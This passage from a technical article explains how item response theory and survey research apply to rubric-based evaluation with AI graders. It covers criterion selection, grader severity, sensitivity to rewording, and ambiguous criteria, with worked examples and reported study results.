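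A very steep slope can also indicate a problem with a criterion. *Item discrimination*, a paper on test design, describes items that give able people an extra advantage because the items also measure a second, unwanted trait. In a rubric, "Organises the advice under headings" might separate strong systems from weak ones only because strong systems format their answers more carefully. A developer who kept the steepest criteria would then reward formatting.

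### Scales with several levels

Some rubrics ask for a rating, for example from 1 to 5, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, gives the probability that the rating $Y$ is at least $k$:

$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

Each threshold $b_k$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of reaching level $k$ or higher. The probability of scoring exactly $k$ is the chance of reaching $k$ or higher minus the chance of reaching $k+1$ or higher. For example, if a three-point scale has $a = 2$ and thresholds at −1 and 1, an average answer (quality 0) has an 88% chance of scoring at least 2 and a 12% chance of scoring 3, so it has a 76% chance of scoring exactly 2.

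A scale with more levels can carry more information, as long as graders use the levels consistently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fitted the graded response model to ratings from seven AI graders, treating four versions of each grading prompt as four items. On three criteria for chatbot conversations, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with a three-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 with a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent gain over five points (0.81 to 0.97). Reliability here measures how precisely the ratings place an answer on the grader's own scale, so the five-point ratings may not be closer to human judgment.

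### Choosing criteria with CalibratedRubric

In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the two-parameter model to choose a small set of criteria from a large pool. Their method removes criteria on which AI graders often disagree, then selects the most informative of the rest. They tested it on 7,959 criteria for 534 tasks in finance, health, general writing and law.

The agreement filter needs no human labels. For each criterion, it counts the answers that the graders judged ($n_{\text{total}}$) and those on which they all gave the same verdict ($n_{\text{agree}}$), and calculates

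$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

The method keeps a criterion if $\hat{q}$ reaches a threshold, which was 0.80 at the strictest setting. At that setting, it keeps a criterion if three graders agree on 12 of 13 answers ($\hat{q} = 0.87$) and drops it if they agree on only 9 ($\hat{q} = 0.67$).

An earlier method kept only criteria on which graders agreed unanimously for every answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues show that this rule would discard more good criteria as developers added systems to the comparison. If three graders each make independent errors on 4.5% of verdicts, they all agree on about 87% of answers, even when the criterion is perfectly clear. The rule would keep such a criterion roughly 25% of the time with ten systems and 6% of the time with twenty.

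The table shows how agreement with the reference labels changed at the strictest setting.

| Tasks | Reference labels | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decision support | AI | 0.851 | 0.971 |
| Financial evidence | AI | 0.883 | 0.973 |
| JudgmentBench (law) | Human | 0.604 | 0.743 |

On the financial tasks, the filter kept fewer than half of the criteria (286 of 624 and 81 of 195), and a language model produced the reference labels. The JudgmentBench result is more important because it uses human labels. Kappa rose steadily on JudgmentBench as stricter thresholds removed more criteria, from 0.661 at a threshold of 0.50 to 0.743 at 0.80.

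Kappa rose because the method discarded criteria that the graders applied badly, not because the graders improved on any criterion. The resulting rubric could be worse if the discarded criteria covered something important that takes judgment to assess. Agreement among the graders was also a weak guide to their agreement with people. Across JudgmentBench criteria, the correlation between the two was only 0.127, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks, where the reference was another model. The AI graders gave positive verdicts more often than people did (56% to 63% of the time, against 47%), and a filter based on agreement can't remove leniency that all the graders share. The filter needs at least three graders, so it brought no gain on HealthBench, where the experiment had two.

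After filtering, the method fits the two-parameter model to the majority verdicts and adds criteria one at a time. At each step it chooses the criterion that most increases

$$U = \sum_g \pi_g \log\bigl(1 + I(\theta_g)\bigr)$$

where $I(\theta_g)$ is the total information so far at quality level $\theta_g$, and $\pi_g$ is the weight given to that level. The logarithm makes repetition less valuable. At a level with no information yet, a criterion with information of 1 raises the logarithm by 0.69, a second one by 0.41 and a third by 0.29. The method therefore soon turns to criteria that distinguish systems at other levels.

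To test the selection, Chen, Sun and colleagues repeatedly split the criteria into random halves, selected criteria from one half, and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking from the other half. On financial decision-support tasks, 49 selected criteria reached the target correlation of 0.95, whereas random selection needed 131. On the evidence tasks, the numbers were 28 and 51. The selected criteria did better than randomly chosen ones in all six sets of responses. Taking the criteria with the most information did almost as well as the step-by-step procedure, which was significantly better only in the two sets with 15 systems.

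A developer who repeatedly grades new systems could save a lot this way. However, the test judged the smaller set against a ranking from other criteria in the same pool, so if the whole pool favoured the wrong systems, the smaller set would too. The method also changes the scoring rule with the type of task, but this did not improve validity in the one comparison with people. The ranking of financial systems correlated at 0.88 with a human ranking with or without the change.

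The results also give little support for estimating a separate slope for each criterion. Chen, Sun and colleagues compared the two-parameter model with the equal-slope model using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The equal-slope model did better on both measures in five of the six sets, and on one measure in the sixth. The data were limited, because the financial sets had 15 systems and three others had six. A criterion written for one task gets one majority verdict per system, so its slope was estimated from at most 15 verdicts. Chen, Sun and colleagues therefore attribute the savings to choosing criteria of suitable difficulty and covering the range of systems.

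The paper also leaves tests for local dependence to future work, so the method may double-count information from near-duplicate criteria. The model fitted worst on the decision-support tasks, which produced the 49-versus-131 result. Because the model forces every slope to be positive, it can't identify a criterion that better systems tend to fail.

### Adding the grader to the model

So far the model has treated verdicts as if every grader were equally strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, adds a term for the grader. For answer $n$, criterion $i$, grader $j$ and rating level $k$, it is

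$$\ln \frac{P(Y_{nij} = k)}{P(Y_{nij} = k-1)} = \theta_n - b_i - s_j - t_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of giving level $k$ rather than the level below. It rises with the answer's quality, $\theta_n$, and falls with the criterion's difficulty, $b_i$, and the grader's severity, $s_j$. The last term, $t_k$, is the threshold between the two levels. Yes-or-no verdicts have only one threshold, which we can include in the difficulty, so the log-odds of "met" are $\theta - b - s$.

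Consider a batch of good answers ($\theta = 1$), an average and a hard criterion ($b = 0$ and 1), and an average and a strict grader ($s = 0$ and 1). The model predicts these shares of "met" verdicts:

| | Average criterion | Hard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average grader | 73% | 50% |
| Strict grader | 50% | 27% |

If the strict grader applies only the average criterion and the average grader applies only the hard one, both report 50%. A researcher with only those two figures might conclude that the graders are equally strict and the criteria equally hard. If the average grader also applied the average criterion, it would report 73%. The researcher could compare that with the strict grader's 50% on the same criterion to see the difference in severity, and with the average grader's own 50% on the hard criterion to see the difference in difficulty. The model can therefore separate severity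 from difficulty only if graders overlap in what they grade.

Overlap is easy to arrange with AI graders, since every model can score every answer. It is much harder with human graders, who are expensive and can read only a limited number of answers.

### How strict AI graders are

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay scoring, used this model to measure the graders' severity. Its author registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Twelve AI graders from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each grader scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the graders also scored 1,400 English essays.

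On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All twelve graders had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Graders with similar correlations can therefore differ by more than a fifth of the scale in the scores they give. Differences between essays and their prompts accounted for 60.2% of the variance in scores, grader severity for 16.7%, disagreements between graders about particular essays for 14.3%, and differences between repeat runs for 7.8%.

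Trained human raters differed much less in severity than the AI graders did. In the English data, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the eleven AI graders' averages spanned 15% to 33%. A range across eleven graders is normally wider than a gap between two, but even adjusting for that, the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the AI graders.

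These differences matter most when a score has to reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the Brazilian essays had passing human scores but failing scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores by their average difference from the human scores on 100 essays cut this figure to 10%. However, another 16% of the essays then passed despite having failing human scores, so about a quarter of the decisions still differed from the human ones. The adjustment corrects for overall severity but not for disagreements about particular essays. The human scores are also a rough standard, since they came from practice-essay websites that gave no information about individual raters.

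Severity also shifted with all five model version changes in the study. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by an average of 133 points, which a school could mistake for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

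A grader's severity leaves a comparison between systems unaffected only if the grader is equally strict with all of them, and developers need to check this. On two of the four sets of English essays, the AI graders were relatively harsher towards better essays. On a third set there was no such pattern, and on the fourth they were relatively harsher towards worse essays.

The audit also tested whether correcting for severity would change which AI graders agreed best with people. It found no change larger than chance could produce, although the test could have missed a small change.

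### When strictness depends on the criterion

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had AI graders apply an existing ten-item survey about hate speech. The items range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The original project had collected ratings of 50,070 social media comments from 11,143 people. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the comment scores and item difficulties from the human data and estimated only the severities and rating thresholds of nine AI models, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. A severe grader here needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

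All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation of 0.52).

Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of model and item, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. On the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech, all nine models were even more likely to answer yes than their general severity predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they were mostly less likely to do so than predicted. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the extreme items more literally than people do but apply the general label more broadly. A single correction for severity would make the scores on some of these items worse.

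On a working scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take more hatefulness than moving from "disagree" to "agree". The fitted thresholds for the dehumanisation, violence and genocide items were out of order, so some middle options were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Agreement between the models did not reveal this problem, since they agreed well on the violence item, with an alpha of 0.758. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring levels, and the human survey designers' own analysis had already reduced all three items to yes-or-no answers.

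AI graders and people can struggle with different cases, even after severity and difficulty are accounted for. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet model to ratings from eight people and another to ratings from 17 fairly small AI models. All of these graders had scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers then measured how far the ratings of each case fell from the many-facet model's predictions. The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but these deviations correlated at only 0.15.

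Comparing three human experts with the larger AI models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for the deviations was still only 0.09. The AI graders had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source. By the study's measure, 75% of those cases were hard for them and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, 35% of cases were hard for the AI graders and 57% were hard for people. Developers who send people only the cases the AI graders are uncertain about may therefore be sending some that people also find hardest. They also can't use human disagreement to predict where an AI grader will go wrong.

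### Correcting human labels

The same model can be applied to the human labels that serve as the standard for AI graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed ratings OpenAI had collected for its summarisation research. Fifteen trained people had rated news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on four seven-point scales. Their agreement was modest (weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50), and some raters were consistently stricter than others. One rater also favoured the middle of the scale.

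Among the AI systems, a T5 model had the highest raw average, ahead of a model trained directly on news summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above both of these models and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its ratings from strict raters, including the one who favoured the middle of the scale, and this had apparently lowered its raw average.

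Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. Many summaries had only one rater, so the comparison between raters relied on those who had rated the same summaries or different summaries of the same article. They could not estimate a joint model of all 19 sources, so they fitted each source separately, and the new ranking depends on how comparable the separate scales are. They also had no independent measure of quality to show that the corrected ranking was closer to the truth. The reanalysis still shows that the choice of raters can affect which system appears best, so an AI grader that disagrees with uncorrected human labels may sometimes be right.

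### How well the theory fits rubrics

Educational tests often have thousands of examinees, whereas AI developers may compare a dozen systems. Many of those systems are related because the same company made them or they were trained on similar data. Land and Bikel removed models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar and still had 114, but few developers have that many. A criterion's estimated difficulty is also relative to the systems in the sample. If the next generation of models meets nearly every criterion, the old estimates may no longer identify the useful criteria.

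Another difficulty is that developers often write a criterion for a single prompt, so it doesn't apply to most of the answers. Yazdani and colleagues therefore have a model write eight answers to every prompt during training, and they estimate the quality of each answer relative to the rubric for that prompt. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion, so it can also estimate them for new criteria. They update the network as verdicts come in.

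The predicted difficulties had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 with the observed ones, so the text contains some information about difficulty. Separate slopes again added almost nothing. When the researchers hid one verdict and predicted it from the others, the model scored 79.5 with separate slopes and 79.4 with equal slopes, on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Averaging the other verdicts scored 69.3, so knowing each criterion's difficulty helped much more than knowing its slope. The remaining dependence between verdicts was concentrated among criteria with similar wording.

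Information-based selection also made training faster. A model trained with only half of the criteria graded met about as many criteria as one trained in the usual way on all of them, and each training step took 24% to 29% less time on the two datasets where the researchers measured it. With all criteria graded, the method beat the usual weighted sum by 1.7 percentage points for the main model tested but made practically no difference for two others. Each result comes from a single training run.

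Estimating quality separately for each prompt puts the estimates on separate scales, so a $\theta$ of 1 on an easy prompt may not mean the same as a $\theta$ of 1 on a hard one. Test designers connect the scales of different exams by including some of the same items in each. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) similarly uses shared criteria to place documents that answer different search queries on one scale. HealthBench's consensus criteria, which recur across conversations, could serve this purpose.

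The models in this section also assume that quality is a single dimension. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found three dimensions, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard were negatively correlated with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model does well on OR-Bench-Hard by helping with harmless requests that look suspicious, and on the other two by refusing harmful ones. If a developer fitted a single-dimension model to all these questions, some good questions could get negative slopes only because they measured a different dimension. A medical rubric could have the same problem if it rewarded both thoroughness and brevity.

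The mismatch is most serious for rare failures. Suppose 98% of answers meet the criterion "Does not recommend a dangerous dose". Even with a discrimination of 2, its information at that point is only 4 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.08. If a developer tests 15 systems that each have a 2% chance of failing, there is a 74% chance that all of them pass. The criterion then looks constant, and CalibratedRubric would assign it no information. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, a large share of them safety questions, because every generative model gave the same answer. This was reasonable for their purpose, since such items can't separate models. But a criterion that nearly every system meets may be the most important one in the rubric for a developer who needs to know whether a system is dangerous.

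Chen, Sun and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest choosing safety criteria by expected loss, the harm from a violation multiplied by the chance that it passes undetected. Suppose a dangerous dose has a harm of 1,000 and appears in 2% of answers. Leaving out the only criterion that would catch it creates an expected loss of 20 per answer. Leaving out a criterion about clear formatting, with a harm of 1 and a failure rate of 50%, creates an expected loss of 0.5. The dose criterion is therefore more important to keep, although it provides far less statistical information. Chen, Sun and colleagues have not tested this rule, because their benchmarks contain no estimates of the harm from each violation.

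## Ambiguous criteria and sensitivity to rewording

The models in the previous section give each criterion a single difficulty. If graders read a criterion in two ways, it has two difficulties, and an answer can pass or fail depending on the reading. Survey researchers have studied where different readings come from. Several teams have measured AI graders' wording sensitivity, which is how much their verdicts change when someone rewords a criterion but keeps its meaning.

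### Where an unclear word enters

In 1984 the psychologist Roger Tourangeau proposed that people answer a survey question in four steps. They work out what the question means, retrieve relevant information from memory, form a judgment, and map that judgment onto one of the available responses. Someone asked how often they exercised last month must decide whether walking to work counts, remember the occasions, estimate a total, and choose between "often" and "sometimes". The ambiguity of "exercise" matters at the first step, and the ambiguity of "often" matters at the last. A misreading at the first step also affects the later ones, because a person who thinks "exercise" means sport won't try to remember any walks.

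A grader's task has similar steps: interpret the criterion, find the relevant passages, decide whether they are good enough, and choose a verdict. A language model may not follow this order internally, but separating the steps helps to locate errors. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 AI graders marked essays from a mock Thai bar exam from 0 to 10, with half points allowed. One grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5. The problem was apparently in turning its judgment into a score.

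### Four sources of ambiguity

The criteria in this table are invented, except for the last, which comes from a dialogue benchmark.

| Source | Criterion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vague degree word | "Lists some side effects" | How many are "some" |
| Undefined term | "Recommends a health professional" | Whether a pharmacist counts |
| Unstated threshold | "Explains how insulin works" | How much explanation is enough |
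| Unmentioned case | "Uses the supplied fact well" | What to do if there is no fact |

People can agree on a vague word without noticing that they mean different things by it. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, gives an example. A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", by which Kent had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

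Undefined terms can also bias survey results. For *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data* (1992), Floyd Fowler used recorded pretest interviews to find questions that respondents had trouble with, then rewrote seven that contained unclear terms. One of them asked how many days a week people had butter. When the new version excluded margarine, more people reported never having butter. Another asked about regular exercise, and more people said yes when the question mentioned walking. The averages changed because many respondents had made the same assumption, rather than different ones that cancelled out, so a larger sample would not have removed the bias.

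Cases near the edge of a definition cause the most trouble. In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997), Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad had people answer government survey questions about fictional households, so the researchers knew the correct answers. When interviewers could not explain the terms, respondents were almost always right if the household clearly fitted the question, but were right only 28% of the time if it did not, such as when they had to decide whether a floor lamp counted as household furniture. A pilot with only clear-cut cases would not have revealed this problem.

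### Separating wording from noise

One way to test an AI grader is to reword its instructions and count how many verdicts change. *JudgeSense* (2026) does this for 880 cases in four grading tasks, each with two instructions that ask for the same decision. It scores a grader by the share of cases in which both wordings produce the same verdict. A grader's verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same, so this score mixes the effect of wording with random variation.

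Repeated runs can separate the two. Suppose the chance that an answer gets "met" is $p_A$ under one wording and $p_B$ under another, and that all runs are independent. The chance that a run with wording A disagrees with a run with wording B is

$$D_{AB} = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$$

The chance that two runs with the same wording disagree, averaged over the two wordings, is

$$D_{\text{same}} = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$$

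Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D_{AB} - D_{\text{same}} = (p_A - p_B)^2$$

If an answer has a 0.9 chance of passing under one wording and a 0.6 chance under another, verdicts disagree 42% of the time between wordings and an average of 33% of the time between repeated runs of the same wording. The raw 42% greatly overstates the effect of wording. The 30-point drop in the chance of passing adds only nine percentage points of disagreement, so the excess can make the effect look small. Developers can avoid both mistakes by running each wording several times and comparing how often each answer passes between wordings.

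### Small edits to a grading prompt

Junhyuk Choi and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made edits so small that a careful reader would ignore them. They compared each original grading prompt with three variants:

- a version with typing errors in five words
- a version with three extra line breaks
- a "paraphrase" that replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms

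Seven graders from four model families used all four versions to score summaries, chatbot replies and images. The versions served as the items in the graded response model described earlier.

The researchers reported two measures. One is the reliability described earlier, which they required to be at least 0.70. The other, prompt consistency ($C_V$), describes how evenly the four versions perform. For each version, they took the answers that had received the same rating and calculated how much their estimated quality varied, then averaged this over the ratings. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean:

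$$C_V = \frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}$$

Lower values of $C_V$ are better, and the researchers considered values up to 0.10 acceptable. If three versions have an average variance of 0.20 and the fourth has 0.30, $C_V$ is about 0.2, which is too high.

No grader met both standards on every criterion. $C_V$ was generally below 0.30 for text but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 for images. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are steadier on text. The fluency scores for summaries fit that conclusion, with a $C_V$ of 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. Coherence was one exception, with 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini.

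They also tried three changes to the prompts for chatbot conversations: more detailed instructions, a request to reason before rating, and longer scales. The table averages their results for the seven graders over five criteria.

| Prompt | $C_V$ | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Detailed | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Detailed instructions lowered $C_V$ for all seven graders, though by only 0.01 for two of them. Adding reasoning had mixed effects. It cut Llama 4 Maverick's $C_V$ from 0.16 to 0.06 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.15 to 0.33. Neither detailed instructions nor reasoning improved reliability much. Longer scales improved reliability, as the previous section described, but did not clearly improve $C_V$.

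Steady results in this test show only limited robustness to rewording. Choi and colleagues deliberately left out full rewordings because they regard a rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test. $C_V$ can also miss important changes in strictness. If a synonym made a grader one level stricter with every answer, the ratings could be about as precise as before, and $C_V$ would barely change.

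### Rewording the whole rubric

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested larger changes with RULERS, a method meant to keep a grader from reinterpreting the rubric each time. A language model converts the rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 points, which the grader uses for every answer. The grader marks each point as absent, partly present or clearly present, and has to quote supporting passages, which a program checks where possible. A statistical adjustment based on 200 human-scored examples then converts the results to the human scale.

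The researchers compared RULERS with other grading methods on essays, summaries and short texts generated from data. GPT-4o-mini graded the texts with the original rubric, a paraphrase and a reordered version. The researchers say they reordered the criteria, but their example lists the score levels from 1 to 5 rather than from 5 to 1.

RULERS agreed with human scores about equally well across the three versions. Agreement tended to shift more for methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric. The difference was smaller for the texts generated from data, whose rubric was short and relatively clear.

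The fixed checklist may not be the only reason for the improvement. The other methods in the main comparison did not use the statistical adjustment, which can hide a change in overall strictness. Agreement with people can also stay the same while many individual scores change. When the researchers went back to interpreting the raw rubric each time, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on the four datasets, but the standard errors were of a similar size. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may preserve any ambiguity in the original rubric. A fixed interpretation makes scoring more consistent even if it is not what the rubric's author meant.

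A grader can also give consistent verdicts because the criterion has little influence on them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 HealthBench conversations and their answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the criteria. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. Some verdicts should perhaps have stayed the same, since an answer that gives no advice fails both "Recommends emergency care" and "Recommends waiting at home". But such cases seem unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts. A test of wording sensitivity therefore needs some edits that should change the verdict as well as some that shouldn't.

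### Where graders disagree

Rewording experiments show that verdicts can change but provide little evidence about which criteria are most at risk. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for patterns in the disagreements between two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The graders applied 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports from three AI research assistants and disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts (21.5%). The researchers then sorted the criteria by keyword.

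| What the criterion asks for | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| A mention | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| An explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| A comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| A list | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Criteria about critical analysis, such as those on strengths and limitations, produced more disagreement than criteria that required a mention, as one would expect if "critical" is open to more interpretations than "mentions". But the pattern is not consistent, because "depth" is also vague and had the lowest disagreement rate. The keyword categories overlap, and several contain few criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the analysis doesn't show that rewriting the criteria would help.

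In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. If the graders had simply misread criteria at random, each would have been the more lenient one about half the time. The imbalance suggests that many criteria were unclear about how much was enough, and that Gemini usually accepted less.

The same paper has a clearer example of an unstated rule, from university chemistry answers. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict on 94% of 32 answers for a criterion about citing reduced repulsion between electrons. For a criterion about *partially* explaining the relationship between potential energy and ionisation energy, it matched on only 16%, far worse than guessing. A separate criterion, worth twice as many points, covered a full explanation. The human graders probably gave the partial credit only to students who had not earned the full credit. But the partial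 criterion didn't include this rule, and read literally, it also covers full explanations.

### Levels that point to something visible

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar contrast in rating scales. They compared three AI graders and two decision models with human ratings, using the same criteria for all. A decision model is a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

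The contrast was sharpest for essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 5. The cohesion descriptions include things a reader can point to, such as transitional words. The grammar levels differ mainly in how many errors they allow: "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", and "few or no". The table shows how often the three AI graders and one of the decision models, Jev, exactly matched the human label.

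| | Cohesion | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| AI graders and Jev | 36–45% | 0.4–19% |
| One human rater against the other | 45% | 50% |

For grammar, the AI graders and Jev scored essays between one and two levels too low on average. The raters had presumably learned in training how many errors such students usually make, so they knew what "some" meant for this group. The AI graders didn't have that reference point, and the criterion described level 5 as "native-like facility".

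Another scale shows that people can apply different standards to the same wording. People used the same wording to rate how interesting replies were in two sets of chatbot conversations. In one set, they gave the top level in 59% of ratings, and the AI graders and Jev scored the replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels lower than people did. In the other set, people gave the top level in 35% of ratings, and the gap was at most 0.31 levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people judged each reply relative to the others in its set.

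This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody varied the wording. Cohesion and grammar differ in other ways, and AI graders may penalise small errors more heavily or avoid the top levels. However, the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, used the same vague grammar levels and matched the human label on 41% or 43% of essays, depending on how it gave its answer. Nothing known about its training explains this result. Close agreement is therefore possible with vague levels, but a developer can't assume that a grader will apply the raters' standard.

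### Cases the rubric does not mention

The criterion about using a supplied fact well comes from the same study. In 18 cases there was no fact to use. The human raters marked all 18 as met, perhaps because the reply had done nothing wrong. Each of the three AI graders marked 12 or 13 of them as not met, since a reply can't use a fact that isn't there. Both readings are reasonable, and the criterion's wording allows either.

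Three examiners in the Thai bar-exam study disagreed about such a case when they marked the same 15 essays using the official grading regulation and a model answer. In three essays, the student reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but did not cite the decisive section of the law. The regulation allows 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 points for one with good reasoning, but it does not specify which range applies when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

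Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners was 0.36 over all 15 essays but 0.73 without the three that had a missing section. For three leading AI graders, the corresponding values were 0.77 and 0.79. The AI graders had noticed the missing section in all three essays, so the dispute was about how the omission should affect the score.

The study counts 22 of the 26 AI graders as siding with the two lenient examiners because they averaged at least 5 points on the three disputed essays. This definition is generous, since only 16 averaged between 6 and 8. But no grader consistently gave scores as low as the strict examiner's. The closest, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33 and gave one of the essays 5.5.

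The study covers only three essays on one question, with one dissenting examiner, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show that agreement among AI graders is poor evidence that a rubric is clear. A developer who looked only at the AI scores would have seen little sign of a gap in the regulation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that choosing the grader that agrees most with a panel of experts favours the majority's reading.

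### Unclear wording or a real difference of opinion

Experts can also interpret a criterion the same way but disagree about whether an answer meets it. Two doctors may both take "recommends the best treatment" to mean the treatment with the best chance of recovery, but favour different drugs. Rewording the criterion would not resolve their disagreement. Several kinds of evidence help to distinguish disagreements like this from those caused by ambiguous wording.

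| Evidence | Suggests an unclear criterion | Suggests a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Graders restate the criterion in their own words | Their versions differ | Their versions match |
| Graders receive a precise definition | Disagreement falls | Disagreement remains |
| Graders apply the criterion to other subjects | They still disagree | They disagree only on contested subjects |

Having the same people grade some answers twice also helps. If they often contradict themselves, at least some of the disagreement is noise. Missing information may also cause disagreement. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed more when they lacked context about the patient, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain.

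None of this evidence is decisive. A language model may produce an explanation to justify a verdict it has already reached. A definition can also create agreement by settling a real dispute arbitrarily. If the Thai Bar Council ruled that a missing citation limits the score to 1, examiners would give similar scores, but some might still consider the rule unfair. So developers should also ask the experts whether they accept the definition. In the Thai case, the regulation has a gap, and the examiners may also disagree about what good legal reasoning requires.

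Rao and Callison-Burch propose having untrained human readers score the learners' essays using the written criteria. If these readers also scored the essays too low, the criteria probably omit a standard that raters learn in training. If their scores matched those of the trained raters, the problem would more likely lie with the AI graders. Giving the AI graders example essays for each level would be a similar test, because the examples would convey some of what the raters had learned.

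### What is wrong with criterion 1

The first criterion in the fever rubric, "Gives appropriate advice about urgency", contains all four sources of ambiguity. "Appropriate" is a vague degree word. "Urgency" could refer to how soon the baby needs care or what kind. The criterion sets no threshold, such as same-day medical assessment. It also does not cover conditional advice, such as going to hospital only if the baby seems drowsy.

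The verdict depends on the reading for some replies but not for others:

| Reply | "Recommends medical care" | "Recommends medical care today" | "Recommends an emergency department now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to an emergency department at once" | Met | Met | Met |
| "Ring your doctor today" | Met | Met | Not met |
| "Book an appointment for tomorrow" | Met | Not met | Not met |

The criterion is worth 5 of the rubric's 20 points, so how a grader reads it can change a reply's score by 0.25. Doctors widely agree that a two-month-old with a fever of 38.5°C needs prompt assessment, so most disagreement about the third reply would come from the wording. The second reply is less clear, because doctors might reasonably differ on whether a phone call is a good enough first step. They differ more over whether a baby of this age who looks well needs a lumbar puncture, and they could disagree about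 a criterion on that subject no matter how carefully it was worded.

The reply in the original example says to take the baby to an emergency department at once, so it meets the criterion on every reading. A developer who tested the criterion only on replies like that would find perfect agreement.

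## What happens when unclear criteria are rewritten

A developer can rewrite an ambiguous criterion so that it has only one meaning. Survey researchers have shown that explaining an unclear question to respondents can make their answers far more accurate, but the interviewers had official definitions to pass on. A language model that rewrites a criterion often has no such definition, so its version may have a meaning that the criterion's author did not intend. AI graders may then agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

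### Interviewers who explained the question

The respondents in the previous section misjudged unusual cases because interviewers could not explain the questions. In the same 1997 experiment, Schober and Conrad let other interviewers explain them. All the respondents answered 12 questions from US government surveys, using fictional floor plans, work descriptions and receipts that the interviewers never saw. Half the cases were simple and half complicated. One question was whether Pat had more than one job. Pat babysat for one family in the simple case and for several in the complicated one. The official definition counts both as one job.

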